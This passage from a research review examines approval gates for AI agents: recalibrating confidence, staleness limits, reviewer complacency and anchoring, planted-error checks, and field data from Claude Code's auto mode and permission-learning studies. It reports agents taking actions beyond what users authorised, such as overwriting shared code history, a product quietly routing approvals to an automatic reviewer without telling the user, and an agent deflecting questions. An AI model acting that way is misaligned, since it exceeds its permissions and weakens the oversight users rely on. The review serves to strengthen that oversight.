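| GPT-5.6 Sol, MemoryArena | 56.2% | 15.6% | 14.1% | 12.6% |
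| Claude Haiku 4.5, MemoryArena | 37.8% | 32.7% | 17.2% | 14.5% |

A correction can therefore carry over to new tasks, but not reliably. On travel planning, most of the improvement came from writing clear rules. On ClawArena, the checks prevented many further violations, but even the best agent broke a preference in more than a third of its answers. Task scores stayed about the same.

Corrections about work quality also carried over somewhat to new tasks. After learning from 60 coding tasks, agents with TellOnce scored 1.6 to 1.8 points higher on their first attempt at new ones than agents with no memory of earlier tasks.

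Zhou and colleagues separately compared their simulation method with real users' correction histories. They acknowledge that simulated feedback can't reproduce the full variety of long-term work with people. They also checked changes to existing rules mainly with small component tests rather than long interactions in which a user's preferences kept changing.

TellOnce's checks guard against a different failure from the three safeguards at an approval gate. They detect when an agent breaks a rule it has learned, but not when the rule is out of date. TellOnce removes a requirement only if the user explicitly withdraws it, although instructions for the current task take priority over stored rules. If Ruth stopped requiring rollback steps for test databases but never said so, the system would keep enforcing the old rule. Enforcing an outdated rule is usually the safer error when the rule adds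 a precaution. An outdated rule that grants permission, such as "always approve changes to the home page", leads to false approvals, so only permission rules need an expiry date.

### Stated confidence when memory may be outdated

Designing an approval gate requires knowing how often the assistant is right when it reports a given confidence, but these experiments mostly measured choices. Hyk and Saisubramanian instruct the language model to rate its confidence from 1 to 10 with every decision, but they don't report how accurate it was at each rating. The data they already have would be enough to check this, and to show whether decisions rated 9 are right as often for kitchen requests as for tidying.

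PAHF provides indirect evidence about confidence, because acting without asking implies that the agent is confident enough in its answer. After the users' preferences changed, the questions-only agent kept acting without asking while getting most household tasks wrong. This is the worst combination for an approval gate, since any check based on the assistant's own confidence would let those decisions through.

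A gate can correct overconfidence by recalibrating, which means replacing the agent's stated confidence with its success rate in past labels. If Ruth's assistant was right on 75 of 100 plans when it reported 90% confidence, the gate would treat 90% as 75%. This correction depends on the kind of task, as Saketos and colleagues' experiments also showed. Before any preferences changed, the PAHF agent with both kinds of feedback was right on 70.5% of household tasks and 41.3% of shopping tasks. If it had been equally confident in both, a correction learned on household tasks would have overstated its accuracy on shopping tasks by 29 percentage points.

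Recalibration also goes out of date. If Ruth changes her mind and the assistant's accuracy at a stated confidence of 90% falls from 75% to 50%, the gate will keep using 75% until new labels arrive. The recalibrated figure therefore needs probes and a staleness limit as much as the original confidence figure does.

#### Adjusting confidence for the age of a memory

An assistant can be right about what its memory implies and wrong about the person. Suppose it has a 95% chance of predicting Ruth's answer if her last answer in that context still reflects her view, but only a 10% chance if she has since changed her mind. If *u* is the chance that she has changed, its real chance of being right is

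0.95 × (1 − *u*) + 0.10 × *u*.

This falls below TeaParty's threshold of 0.8 once *u* exceeds about 18%. If an assistant reports 95% without considering the age of its memory, it has left *u* out of the calculation.

The formula also gives a way to choose a staleness limit. If Ruth's preferences in a context last *D* days on average and are equally likely to change on any day, the chance that she has changed her mind *d* days after her last answer is 1 − exp(−*d*/*D*). That chance reaches 18% after about 0.20*D* days.

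| Average time between changes of mind | Days until the assistant should ask |
|---|---|
| 36 days | 7 |
| 90 days | 17 |
| 266 days | 52 |

TeaParty's seven-day limit therefore makes sense if Ruth changes her mind about once every five weeks in each context. By the earlier calculation, its 15% exploration rate makes sense if she does so about once every nine months (266 days), at five plans a day. The two settings therefore suit people whose preferences change at very different rates, though the comparison depends on the assumed costs and accuracies. A less accurate assistant should ask sooner. If it predicts her answer only 85% of the time when its memory is current, the limit for *D* = 36 falls from seven days to about two and a half.

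## Studies of the people who give the corrections

Probes, staleness limits and accuracy records all treat Ruth's answers as correct. The gate counts her approval as a match whether she studied the plan or just clicked through it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) analyses teams of a person and a model, and separates the correct answer from the answer the person gives. Ruth's gate can't separate the two, because Ruth is its only source for the correct answer. The closest thing to a correct answer is what she would decide after reading the plan properly.

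### How missed errors pass the accuracy check

Suppose the assistant is right about 80% of plans, all its errors are approvals that Ruth should overturn, and she waves half of them through. Her answers match its predictions on the 80% it got right and on another 10% it got wrong. Its measured accuracy is therefore 90%, which passes TeaParty's threshold of 85%. If *A* is the true accuracy and *m* is the share of errors she misses, then

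measured accuracy = *A* + (1 − *A*) × *m*.

An assistant with 80% accuracy reaches the threshold once Ruth misses a quarter of its errors, and one with 70% accuracy reaches it once she misses half. Collecting more labels doesn't help, because if she keeps missing errors at the same rate, the accuracy estimate becomes more precise but stays too high.

Missed errors also delay the detection of drift. In the earlier example, accuracy fell from 95% to 50% after 100 labels. If Ruth misses half the errors she sees, 50% accuracy looks like 75%. Detection then takes about 100 new labels instead of 29, and the assistant makes about 283 errors while acting alone before the drift is detected, instead of 82. If its accuracy fell only to 70%, its recorded accuracy would level off at 85% and might never fail the check.

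A careless approval also restarts the staleness clock, which gives the assistant another week of autonomy.

Some learning methods rely even more heavily on human attention. In *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation*, Peng, Mo and colleagues (2025) train agents, including simulated drivers, while a person watches and can take over at any moment. They treat actions the person didn't interrupt as aligned with that person's preferences. This is reasonable if the person is watching closely, but a distracted supervisor would appear to agree with everything the agent does.

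### Complacency, rare errors and anchoring

Psychologists studied how people oversee automation in cockpits and control rooms long before AI agents existed. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews experiments on two related failures. Complacency means monitoring an automated system too little, and it appears when other tasks compete for the operator's attention. Automation bias leads people to follow an aid's wrong advice or to overlook a problem the aid didn't flag. Both affect experts and novices. Practice alone doesn't eliminate complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias.

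Complacency can make people miss most of an automated system's failures. In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993), students steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while watching for failures in an automated system that monitored the engines. They caught about 82% of failures when the system's reliability alternated between high and low, but only about 33% when it stayed constant. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they detected failures well in both cases. Ruth's situation is closer to the worse condition, since she answers questions in the middle of other work and her assistant's performance may be steady for months.

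Using a less reliable assistant wouldn't solve the problem. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes research in which people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than people who did the task by hand. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, people also get worse at picking out infrequent, unpredictable signals the longer they work, and studies suggest that nobody can sustain efficient attention for hours.

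People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects in cluttered pictures. When half the pictures contained a tool, the volunteers missed 7% of the tools. They missed 16% when one picture in ten contained a tool, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

If the same pattern held for plans, it would hardly change a good assistant's accuracy record. An assistant that was right 99% of the time would be recorded as 99.3% accurate if Ruth missed 30% of its errors. The harm would come from individual bad plans. With a 15% exploration rate, Ruth would see only 15% of the bad plans and miss 30% of those, so she would stop about 10% of them. Searching pictures is different from reading plans, though, so the size of the effect at an approval gate is unknown.

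Anchoring happens when an answer someone has already seen influences their own judgement. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested it with 19 veterinary radiologists who read X-ray images with help from an AI tool. Those who recorded a provisional answer before seeing the tool's findings agreed with the tool less often, whether or not it was right. So if Ruth sees "approve, 91% confident" above a plan, she may agree partly because of the label.

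### How well people review AI agents

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 unpaid volunteers to approve or refuse requests from an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Each volunteer judged 12 requests, half of which broke a restriction the user had set. In one scenario, the agent is allowed to send an auditor only summary totals but asks to send a file built from raw invoice rows.

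Twenty volunteers used each of four displays. The table's last two columns apply their error rates to Ruth's gate, treating an unsafe request as a plan the assistant wrongly approved.

| What the reviewer saw | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time | Measured accuracy if truly 80% | Measured accuracy if truly 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s | 84.3% | 89.8% |
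| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s | 80.7% | 87.7% |
| Details, the user's restriction and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s | 76.5% | 84.8% |
| The same facts, organised around the action's consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s | 73.5% | 82.8% |

These figures also include wrong labels from reviewers refusing good requests, which lower measured accuracy and partly hide the effect of missed errors. A 15-point difference between two assistants shrinks to about 5.5 points with the short description and about 9 points with the best display. But with the best display, a perfect assistant would score only 85.8%, and one that was right 95% of the time would fail TeaParty's check. A fixed threshold therefore corresponds to a different true accuracy depending on the reviewer and the display.

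The first two displays didn't show the user's restriction, so reviewers missed some violations because they lacked information, not because they were careless. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance. After adjustment, the best display reduced unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. Half of the requests were unsafe, far more than Ruth would see from a good assistant, so reviewers at a real gate might miss a larger share of the unsafe ones.

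Reviewers who take more time don't necessarily catch more errors. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, gave 12 employees of a large technology company the finished work of an agent that answers questions by browsing the web. Each employee judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and spent almost four minutes per answer. They could search the web while checking. Their accuracy was 73% with the agent's ordinary record of its steps and 77% with a new display that listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions.

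The detailed results imply that participants accepted 11 of 24 wrong answers with each display, close to the one-half in the opening example. When they wrongly accepted an answer, their average confidence was 3.6 out of 7 with the old display and 4.8 with the new one. In a separate study, participants often defended a wrong answer by saying the agent's process looked reasonable. Asking Ruth how sure she is would therefore be a poor way to filter out bad labels.

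Both experiments used tasks with answers the researchers considered correct, but decisions at an approval gate depend on the user's preferences. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, studied requests where this difference matters. The study's 113 participants supervised an assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions. Among those who decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, although nobody had asked it to. Many may have wanted the call, in which case their approval would be a correct label at Ruth's gate.

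The results for permanently deleting an old timesheet are more worrying. Of the people who decided on every action, 35% approved the deletion. Another group first wrote standing rules for kinds of action, and most chose "ask me" for deletions. When the request came, 17 of the 29 people who saw it approved the deletion. The fixed rule that always asks Ruth about deletions therefore protects her records only if she refuses the bad requests.

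### Whether more questions produce worse answers

A higher exploration rate gives the gate more labels but also gives Ruth more to read. Of the software practitioners surveyed in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 33.6% said they had become less careful with permission requests over time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files. Problems with user review contributed to 105 of them, and in 80 the user had allowed actions to run without prompts. The paper concludes that frequent, uninformative prompts drive people to always allow actions, which would leave a gate with no labels.

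Fewer questions don't necessarily produce better answers. Some of Yan's participants saw only ten requests, including all seven actions that went beyond the instructions, because a model had already approved the other eight. This group spent longer on each request, about 12 seconds instead of 8, but approved 46.1% of those seven actions, compared with 40.3% among people who decided on all 18 requests. The difference in approvals could easily be chance, and a session of about 11 minutes can't reveal fatigue that builds up over weeks.

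*Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) simulates a reviewer to find the point at which asking more questions starts to reduce safety. The reviewer makes no mistakes up to a set number of reviews, its capacity. After that, each review lowers the chance of catching a dangerous action by 2 percentage points, to a minimum of 20%. The gate, which decides which actions the reviewer sees, was safest when it sent 64% to 72% of 125 actions. With a capacity of 25 reviews, 42% of dangerous actions got through at the safest rate, compared with 57% when the gate sent every action.

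Those percentages can't be used to set a random exploration rate, because 83 of the 125 actions needed a person. The fatigue curve can still illustrate the trade-off. Suppose Ruth's projects produce 200 plans a day, she can review ten before tiring, and she recovers overnight. Suppose also that the assistant is right 80% of the time and that she sees only random probes.

| Exploration rate | Questions a day | Errors shown to Ruth | Errors she catches | Measured accuracy |
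|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 | 2 | 2.0 | 80.0% |
| 15% | 30 | 6 | 5.2 | 82.8% |
| 30% | 60 | 12 | 7.1 | 88.1% |
| 60% | 120 | 24 | 9.5 | 92.1% |

In this example, raising the exploration rate always catches more errors but makes the record less accurate. At about 42 questions a day, a rate of 21%, the assistant starts to pass the 85% check. The gate would then reduce supervision because Ruth was too tired to find the errors.

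The exact turning point depends on a fatigue curve that Turan assumed and did not measure. Turan proposes fitting the curve to real reviewers, which would be the first such measurement for agents' actions that Turan knows of. Until then, a designer can't know whether a 15% rate is too high for a particular person. At Ruth's usual workload of 200 plans a week, that rate produces about six questions a working day, fewer than the smallest capacity in Turan's simulation.

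### Why corrections become rarer

Suppose Ruth corrected 20% of plans in the spring and 10% in the autumn. The assistant may have improved from 80% to 90% accuracy. Ruth may have stopped looking carefully and now miss half its errors. Or her standards may have moved towards the assistant's, so she accepts half of what she used to reject. All three would produce the same match rate, and the correction-rate rule that Weber and Taneja use for promotion would treat them alike.

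Real reviewing records are hard to interpret for this reason. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents for public software projects. Over seven months and 11,429 reviews, their approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. The average number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between the first and last tenths of their reviews.

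The researchers looked for other explanations. The typical size of the agents' submissions didn't change. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell, so reviewers weren't simply becoming more lenient towards everyone. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, in which people check less after many uneventful reviews. One reason is that the reviewers whose approvals rose most also reduced their comments most.

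Better code could also explain that last piece of evidence, since even a careful reviewer writes fewer comments when there are fewer faults to find. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they had no direct measure of code quality and can't rule out that the agents improved.

Response time was no better as a measure of attention. The median delay before a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, probably because submissions waited longer in a queue. A gate that used response time to judge care could count this waiting time as attention.

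Researchers have paid less attention to whether people's standards shift. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues found that some people changed what they counted as success after seeing an agent's output. One participant, who had asked for every tuna appetizer on a recipe site, noticed that the agent had found only five of six and decided this was "probably good enough". Such changes within an hour make it plausible that people's standards drift towards an agent's over months, but don't show that they do.

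### Tests that tell the explanations apart

Ordinary approvals can't distinguish between the three explanations, so a gate needs answers collected under different conditions. The table lists the expected result of each test.

| Test | The assistant improved | Ruth stopped looking | Ruth's standards moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | She still catches them | She misses more of all kinds | She accepts only faults she no longer minds |
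| Second reviewer | Finds few faults in her approvals | Finds faults that she accepts as faults | Finds faults, but she defends her approvals |
| Answer before seeing the assistant's | Still matches | Matches less if she was copying its answer | Matches if her new standard is settled |
| Old rejected plans, shown again | She rejects them again | She may approve until someone points out the fault | She approves and can explain why |

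#### Planted errors

Weber and Taneja recommend seeded checks, or planted errors. For Ruth, the gate could take a database plan she recently approved, remove its rollback step and present it among the probes. The gate must never let the altered plan run, even if she approves it. It should also keep the result out of the assistant's accuracy record and tell her afterwards what she missed.

Airports have long used this method. In threat image projection, software adds pictures of weapons to X-ray images of passengers' bags and then tells the screener which were artificial. A laboratory study supports the idea that such practice can keep people alert. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks*, Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues (2007) found that short bursts of practice with frequent targets and full feedback reduced misses of rare targets, while several other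 methods failed. The benefit carried over into periods when targets were rare and there was no feedback.

According to their explanation, rarity made people less willing to say that a target was present, but no worse at telling targets from other objects. Planting more errors could therefore make Ruth refuse more good plans as well as more bad ones.

Ten planted errors are enough to find a serious lapse. If reviewers must catch at least seven to pass, one who catches 90% of errors has about a 99% chance of passing, and one who catches half has a 17% chance. Planting ten a month would add about 8% to Ruth's 30 weekly probes.

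The catch rate can also be used to correct the accuracy record. If Ruth corrects 10% of ordinary probes and catches half the planted errors, the assistant's true error rate is about 0.10/0.5, or 20%. With only ten planted errors the estimate is rough, because catching five would be consistent with a true accuracy from about 58% to 87%. The estimate also assumes that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones and that she never rejects good plans.

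The strongest objection to planting flawed plans at an approval gate is that someone has to know what Ruth would reject. Removing a step she currently requires is a fair test, but planted plans can't test for errors nobody has thought of. She may also learn to recognise the planted plans, or resent being tested without warning. Asking for her agreement in advance would reduce the resentment without revealing which plans are planted. The gate could then let her approvals restart the staleness clock only if she has recently caught enough of the planted errors.

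#### A second reviewer

A colleague could independently review some of the plans that Ruth has answered. If each finds 10 faults in the same 100 plans, and five of those faults are found by both, the estimated total is 10 × 10/5, or 20. Ecologists use this method to estimate animal populations by marking and recapturing animals. It would correctly put the assistant's accuracy at 80%, whereas Ruth's answers alone suggested 90%.

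The estimate of how many errors there are is reliable only if the two people miss errors independently. If both find the obvious ones and overlook the subtle ones, the estimate is too low. Parasuraman and Manzey found that automation bias affects teams as well as individuals, so adding a person doesn't guarantee an independent check. Even if the reviewers were independent, if each missed half the errors, a quarter would escape both, and an assistant with 80% accuracy would score 85%.

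The test also takes time from a second person, who isn't Ruth. When Turan had a language model label 125 actions in three different reviewer roles, the "pragmatic" reviewer called 87 safe and the "cautious" one 45. Human reviewers with different attitudes to risk could disagree in the same way. So if a colleague objects to a plan, it should go back to Ruth, and the objection should not count as the correct answer.

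#### Answering before seeing the assistant's answer

The change that adds the least work is to hide the assistant's prediction until Ruth has read the plan and answered. She has to read the plan anyway, and Fogliato and colleagues found that asking for provisional answers first didn't lengthen the task. The gate could hide the prediction for every probe, or for a random half and then compare the match rates of the two halves. If the assistant matches 92% of her answers when she sees its prediction first and 80% when she doesn't, anchoring is a likely cause of the difference.

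Hiding the assistant's answer doesn't ensure that Ruth reads what she is approving. If she approves everything out of habit, her answers will still match those of an assistant that nearly always approves, so this test also needs planted errors. Hiding the answer can also make a good assistant look worse. The radiologists who gave their own answer first resisted correct advice as well as incorrect advice, and they rated the tool as less useful. If Ruth's first answer differs from the assistant's, the gate could show her the assistant's prediction, let her revise her answer, and keep both versions. Her first answer measures how well the assistant predicts her unaided judgment, and her second shows whether it noticed something she missed.

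#### Showing old plans again

The gate can occasionally show Ruth a plan she rejected months ago, without her old answer, to test whether her standards have changed. If she approves it, the gate should show her the earlier rejection and let her say whether she has changed her mind. It should stop using the old label if she has, but keep it if she overlooked the fault this time. Reviewing one such plan a week would take her less than a minute if she worked as quickly as Hossain's volunteers did. But she may remember her earlier decision, and a plan from last year may no longer fit the project.

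## Evidence from systems in use

The largest published records of people supervising AI agents come from coding agents, which write software and run commands on a user's computer. These records include how often users approve, refuse and interrupt, but little direct evidence on the three safeguards. Claude Code, the coding agent with the most published data, doesn't appear to have any of them.

### Approvals and interruptions in coding agents

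Until August 2026, Claude Code by default asked for approval before running a command or changing a file, but users could turn this off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also rose, from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops) among users with around 10 sessions to about 9% among experienced users.

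Anthropic interprets this as experienced users switching from approving each step to watching and intervening when needed. That is plausible, but the figures don't measure whether watching catches the problems that approving each step would have caught. The experienced users may also have been readier to delegate from the start, since they used the agent so heavily. The data cover users who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared five months later, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged at least five a day.

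A gate would also often be wrong if it counted every interruption as a correction. When Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 5% changed the requirements partway through a task.

Counting uninterrupted work as agreement would overstate how often users agree with an agent. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions, mostly from Claude Code, from open-source developers who had agreed to share their logs. Users interrupted 4.5% of turns, and in another 45.7% they objected afterwards by correcting the agent, rejecting its work or reporting a failure. An accuracy check that counted every uninterrupted turn as agreement would record 95.5% agreement, although users let only about half the turns pass without objection. Language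 models classified the objections, and some were bug reports rather than disagreements with a decision, so the actual overstatement may be smaller.

The same data show why acceptance is a weak measure of quality. Users kept 65.0% of the agent's output when agents wrote at least 99% of the committed code, and 55.9% when people and agents wrote it together. Yet the code written almost entirely by agents introduced about 3.2 times as many security vulnerabilities per line. Baumann and colleagues caution that users may keep more code because it is better or because they check it less. The vulnerability figures favour less checking as the explanation, though the two groups may have worked on different tasks.

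### What a high approval rate can hide

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives 97%, but the two figures may come from different samples and don't establish a trend. When the agent presents a plan instead of a single action, users reject it 39% of the time.

An agent that always predicted "approve" would pass TeaParty's accuracy check on permission prompts, where it would match 97% of answers, but fail on plans, where it would match only 61%. If one context combined the two, with nine permission prompts for every plan, the overall match rate would be 93%, which would hide the failure on plans.

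An agent that sets its own autonomy by the user's approval rate is even more exposed to approvals given without reading. *Hedwig* (2026) describes such a coding agent, tested with two scripted users. One approved 95% of requests, so the agent inferred that this user wanted fewer check-ins and that it could skip the plan review for low-risk work. The average Claude Code user approves more often than that, whether or not they read the prompts. To limit the damage, a fixed rule stops Hedwig from skipping the review when there are signs of serious risk, such as a change to security-sensitive files.

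A 97% approval rate could mean that most commands are safe. To find out what people do with unsafe ones, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no effect. The testers refused 13.6% of these commands overall, but the rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a language-model classifier decides whether to approve commands in place of the user, blocked 89% of the same commands.

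If Ruth were as inattentive to plans as the testers were to commands, an assistant whose approvals were all wrong would still match about 86% of her answers and pass the accuracy check.

Probes are also less useful because people and the classifier tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier let 116 of the dangerous commands through, and the testers refused only six of those (5%), compared with 15% of the commands it blocked. In this test, people were therefore worse at judging the commands that probes would send them. More probes would not fix this without a better way of getting people to read them.

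The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than Ruth would. Each faced one planted command, and the company that sells auto mode commissioned the comparison. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant approval requests don't produce safe behaviour. But he points out that auto mode would still have missed 11% of the commands, and asks for more independent confirmation that it resists malicious instructions hidden in what the agent reads.

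Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged in May and June 2026. A model classified 6.3% of those with manual approval as containing a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to modes, and people doing riskier work may have preferred to approve actions themselves, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the study with testers.

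### How Claude Code's automatic approval decides

Anthropic's auto mode allows file reading and edits inside the project without checks. For other actions, such as shell commands, a classifier runs a fast check that either allows the action or flags it for a slower check that reasons about it. The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't mislead it. Its instructions come from a fixed template, to which users can add trusted systems, blocked actions and exceptions. Anthropic describes no mechanism for learning an individual user's preferences from corrections across sessions.

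The classifier approved 17% of 52 real actions that went beyond what a user had authorised, which is the closest published figure to a false-approval rate. Anthropic took these actions from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it later, so the set leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The classifier also wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions by employees' agents.

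In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. A request to clean up a proposed code change, for example, doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's shared history. Ruth's gate could make the same mistake by treating her approval of one database move as permission for a similar move involving customer records.

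Claude Code returns to asking the user if the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session. This resembles an accuracy check, but it counts blocked actions rather than mistakes, so a classifier that wrongly allowed everything would never trigger it.

Permission settings can also stay in force after the judgement behind them no longer holds. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and nearly all of these users had rules broad enough to allow almost any command. Anthropic does not describe an expiry date for these rules. Auto mode ignores the broadest ones while it is on but restores them when the user switches it off.

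From August 14, 2026, auto mode was the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans. On October 22, Anthropic announced that most Claude apps would follow the next week. If the classifier performs as well in use as it did in tests, many users will be safer. They will also answer far fewer permission questions, so developers will have fewer labels for checking whether automatic decisions still match what users want.

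Users may not know which decisions they have delegated. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in late May and early June 2026. With "Needs approval" selected, Claude sometimes used an automatic reviewer without telling the user, and in one case the reviewer let it create an email draft. A gate built on such a product couldn't treat the user's silence as agreement. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, let users turn automatic review on or off only for all tools in a session at once, so they couldn't grant autonomy for web pages while withholding it for databases.

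### Learning which permissions a person would grant

Phone makers faced this problem earlier, when apps began requesting location data, text messages and call records too often for users to answer every request. Wijesekera, Baokar and colleagues (2017), in *The Feasibility of Dynamically Granted Permissions*, studied 131 people who used modified Android phones for an average of 32 days. Once a day, each phone picked a request at random, favouring the most frequent kinds, and prompted its owner to say whether they would have allowed it.

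These questions worked like probes because the phone showed them after it had already granted access. Participants gave 4,224 answers and wanted to refuse 60% of the requests. Their answers had no effect on the phone, so refusing could not break an app, which may have raised that share.

The researchers used the answers to compare Android's rule at the time with a model that learned from each person's past decisions and circumstances.

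| Method | Median accuracy | Decisions that granted unwanted access |
|---|---|---|
| Ask on an app's first request for each kind of data, then repeat that answer | 84.6% | 10.0% |
| Learned model | 92.2% | 4.2% |

The model was right on 96.2% of its high-confidence predictions, which made up about 90% of the total, and on 72% of the rest. Sending every low-confidence case to the user would have removed about 2.8 errors per 100 requests and left about 3.4. More than half the errors were in high-confidence predictions, and the random questions revealed them.

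Average accuracy also hid a large difference between people. About 53% of participants allowed or refused almost everything, and the model's median accuracy for them was 99.2%. For the other 47%, whose answers depended more on circumstances, it was 75.5%. If the model had to reach 85% accuracy for each person before deciding alone, it could do so for a typical member of the first group but not the second. The first group's high score is weak evidence of the model's skill, since a person who refuses everything without thinking is easy to predict.

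For people who are hard to predict, Wijesekera and colleagues suggest that the phone could limit its questions and accept lower accuracy, or return to Android's simpler rule. This is almost the opposite of an accuracy check, and their reason was the volume of requests. The phones logged a sensitive request about every six seconds, so a 15% exploration rate would have meant about 2,160 questions a day. At that volume, a gate needs both a percentage and a limit on the number of probes, such as the study's one a day.

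In a further test, the model learned from a new user's answers to the first request of each kind. It reached 96.8% accuracy after 12 questions, fewer than random selection had used. The two tests used different training and test cases, so they don't prove that a model learns faster from new kinds of request. But a gate could sensibly use both methods, asking about unfamiliar cases to learn and random ones to measure its accuracy.

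Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, applied a similar idea to agents that use personal data, such as one that gives a traveller's details to a booking service. Their 205 participants judged invented scenarios on a website, so this was not field use. The model used each person's earlier decisions and those of similar people, and was right 85.1% of the time. With a stricter confidence threshold, it was right 94.4% of the time but left some requests undecided.

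Wu and colleagues report a precision of 92.8% and a recall of 85.2%. If "allow" was the positive class, 7.2% of the access the model granted was unwanted. Together, the figures imply that unwanted grants made up about 4.6% of all decisions, close to the 4.2% for phones. But these participants wanted to refuse only about 30% of requests, half the share in the phone study. The model therefore allowed about 15% of the requests that people wanted to refuse, compared with about 7% for the phone model. A gate's designer should report unwanted grants both as a share of all decisions and as a share of the requests people wanted to refuse, because the first figure can look low simply when bad requests are rare.

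The model was right 66.9% of the time with no earlier decisions from a person, and decisions from one to four queries improved this by 10.8%. This supports collecting a few labels before an agent acts alone. TeaParty's gate no longer requires those labels.

Neither study tested a lasting change in what people wanted. Wijesekera and colleagues proposed retraining their model as new answers arrived, and a version of it was right on 93.8% of the latest answers. But their data covered only six weeks, and they did not measure how well the model recovered after someone changed their mind.

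### Random exceptions in fraud and credit models

A fraud model has the gate's problem in reverse, because the firm never learns whether a blocked payment was honest. Like the lender in Prati and de Faria's analysis, the firm could fill this gap with random audits, letting through a small random share of the payments its model would block.

Suppose the model would block 10,000 payments a month and the firm lets 1% of them through. If 30 of those 100 payments prove honest, about 3,000 of the 10,000 were probably honest too. The firm can then judge whether its model is too strict, but it bears the loss from the other 70.

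Ruth's gate gets its random labels more safely than a fraud model does by making exceptions. A probe holds the plan until she answers, which takes her attention and delays the work but doesn't expose her database to extra risk. Probes also reveal plans that the assistant would have wrongly approved, whereas a fraud model's exceptions reveal good payments that it would have blocked.

The fraud model has the advantage of not depending on a reviewer's opinion. A customer may eventually report a fraudulent payment, though possibly months later. Ruth's answer arrives sooner but may be careless. When software can check a plan's outcome, such as whether a restored database matches the original, the gate should record that outcome along with her answer.

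### Reports from individual projects

Some developers describe how they manage corrections in their own systems. These accounts are single, self-reported cases without comparison groups, so they are more useful for showing how records can go wrong than for estimating how often they do.

GitHub's *CorrectionOps* describes a pattern for an agent that labels or routes items such as bug reports, but reports no results from using it. At first, the agent only records what it would do and the version of its instructions, while people make the real decisions. The system later compares the agent's choices with theirs and can propose new instructions. The agent may act directly only once it has met conditions that the team set in advance.

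During this trial period, every decision a person makes provides a label, including on cases where the agent was confident, and the person needn't see the agent's answer first. Recording the instruction version prevents an old version's success from counting towards a new one. The pattern requires evidence in a similar way to an accuracy check, but GitHub gives no threshold, staleness limit or exploration rate. Once the agent begins to act directly, corrections arrive only if someone notices a mistake, so the team would then need to add probes.

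A project can also store a lesson correctly and never use it. *How Bob's Lessons Self-Correct* (Bob, 2026) is a report published in the name of an autonomous coding agent that starts a new session every 30 minutes. The agent's software adds written lessons to a session when their keywords match the work. Of 147 active lessons, 61 had not appeared in the previous 14 days. For 50 of these, no relevant situation had come up. Six should have appeared, but their keywords did not match, and the remaining five were special cases.

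Ruth's assistant could fail in the same way if it filed her rollback rule under "database move" and a later plan used the word "migration". Counting how often a relevant rule reaches the assistant would reveal this failure without asking her anything.

Bob's system also estimates which lessons help, using data from 2,058 sessions. It found 31 lessons with a statistically significant benefit and attributed every apparently harmful result to other causes, such as outdated files or lessons that appear mostly in difficult sessions. The scores came from language models rather than human corrections, and they shifted noticeably when the project changed the grading models. The system explores by trying lessons whose value is uncertain, but this produces no new evidence of what a person wants.

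TeaParty's gate saves a transcript with separate fields for the agent's question and the human's reply. According to the documentation, the empty entries that timeouts leave can lead to a loop in which the agent deflects questions instead of answering them. The agent reads the transcript before later decisions, so a plausible cause is that it takes earlier non-answers as examples of how to respond.

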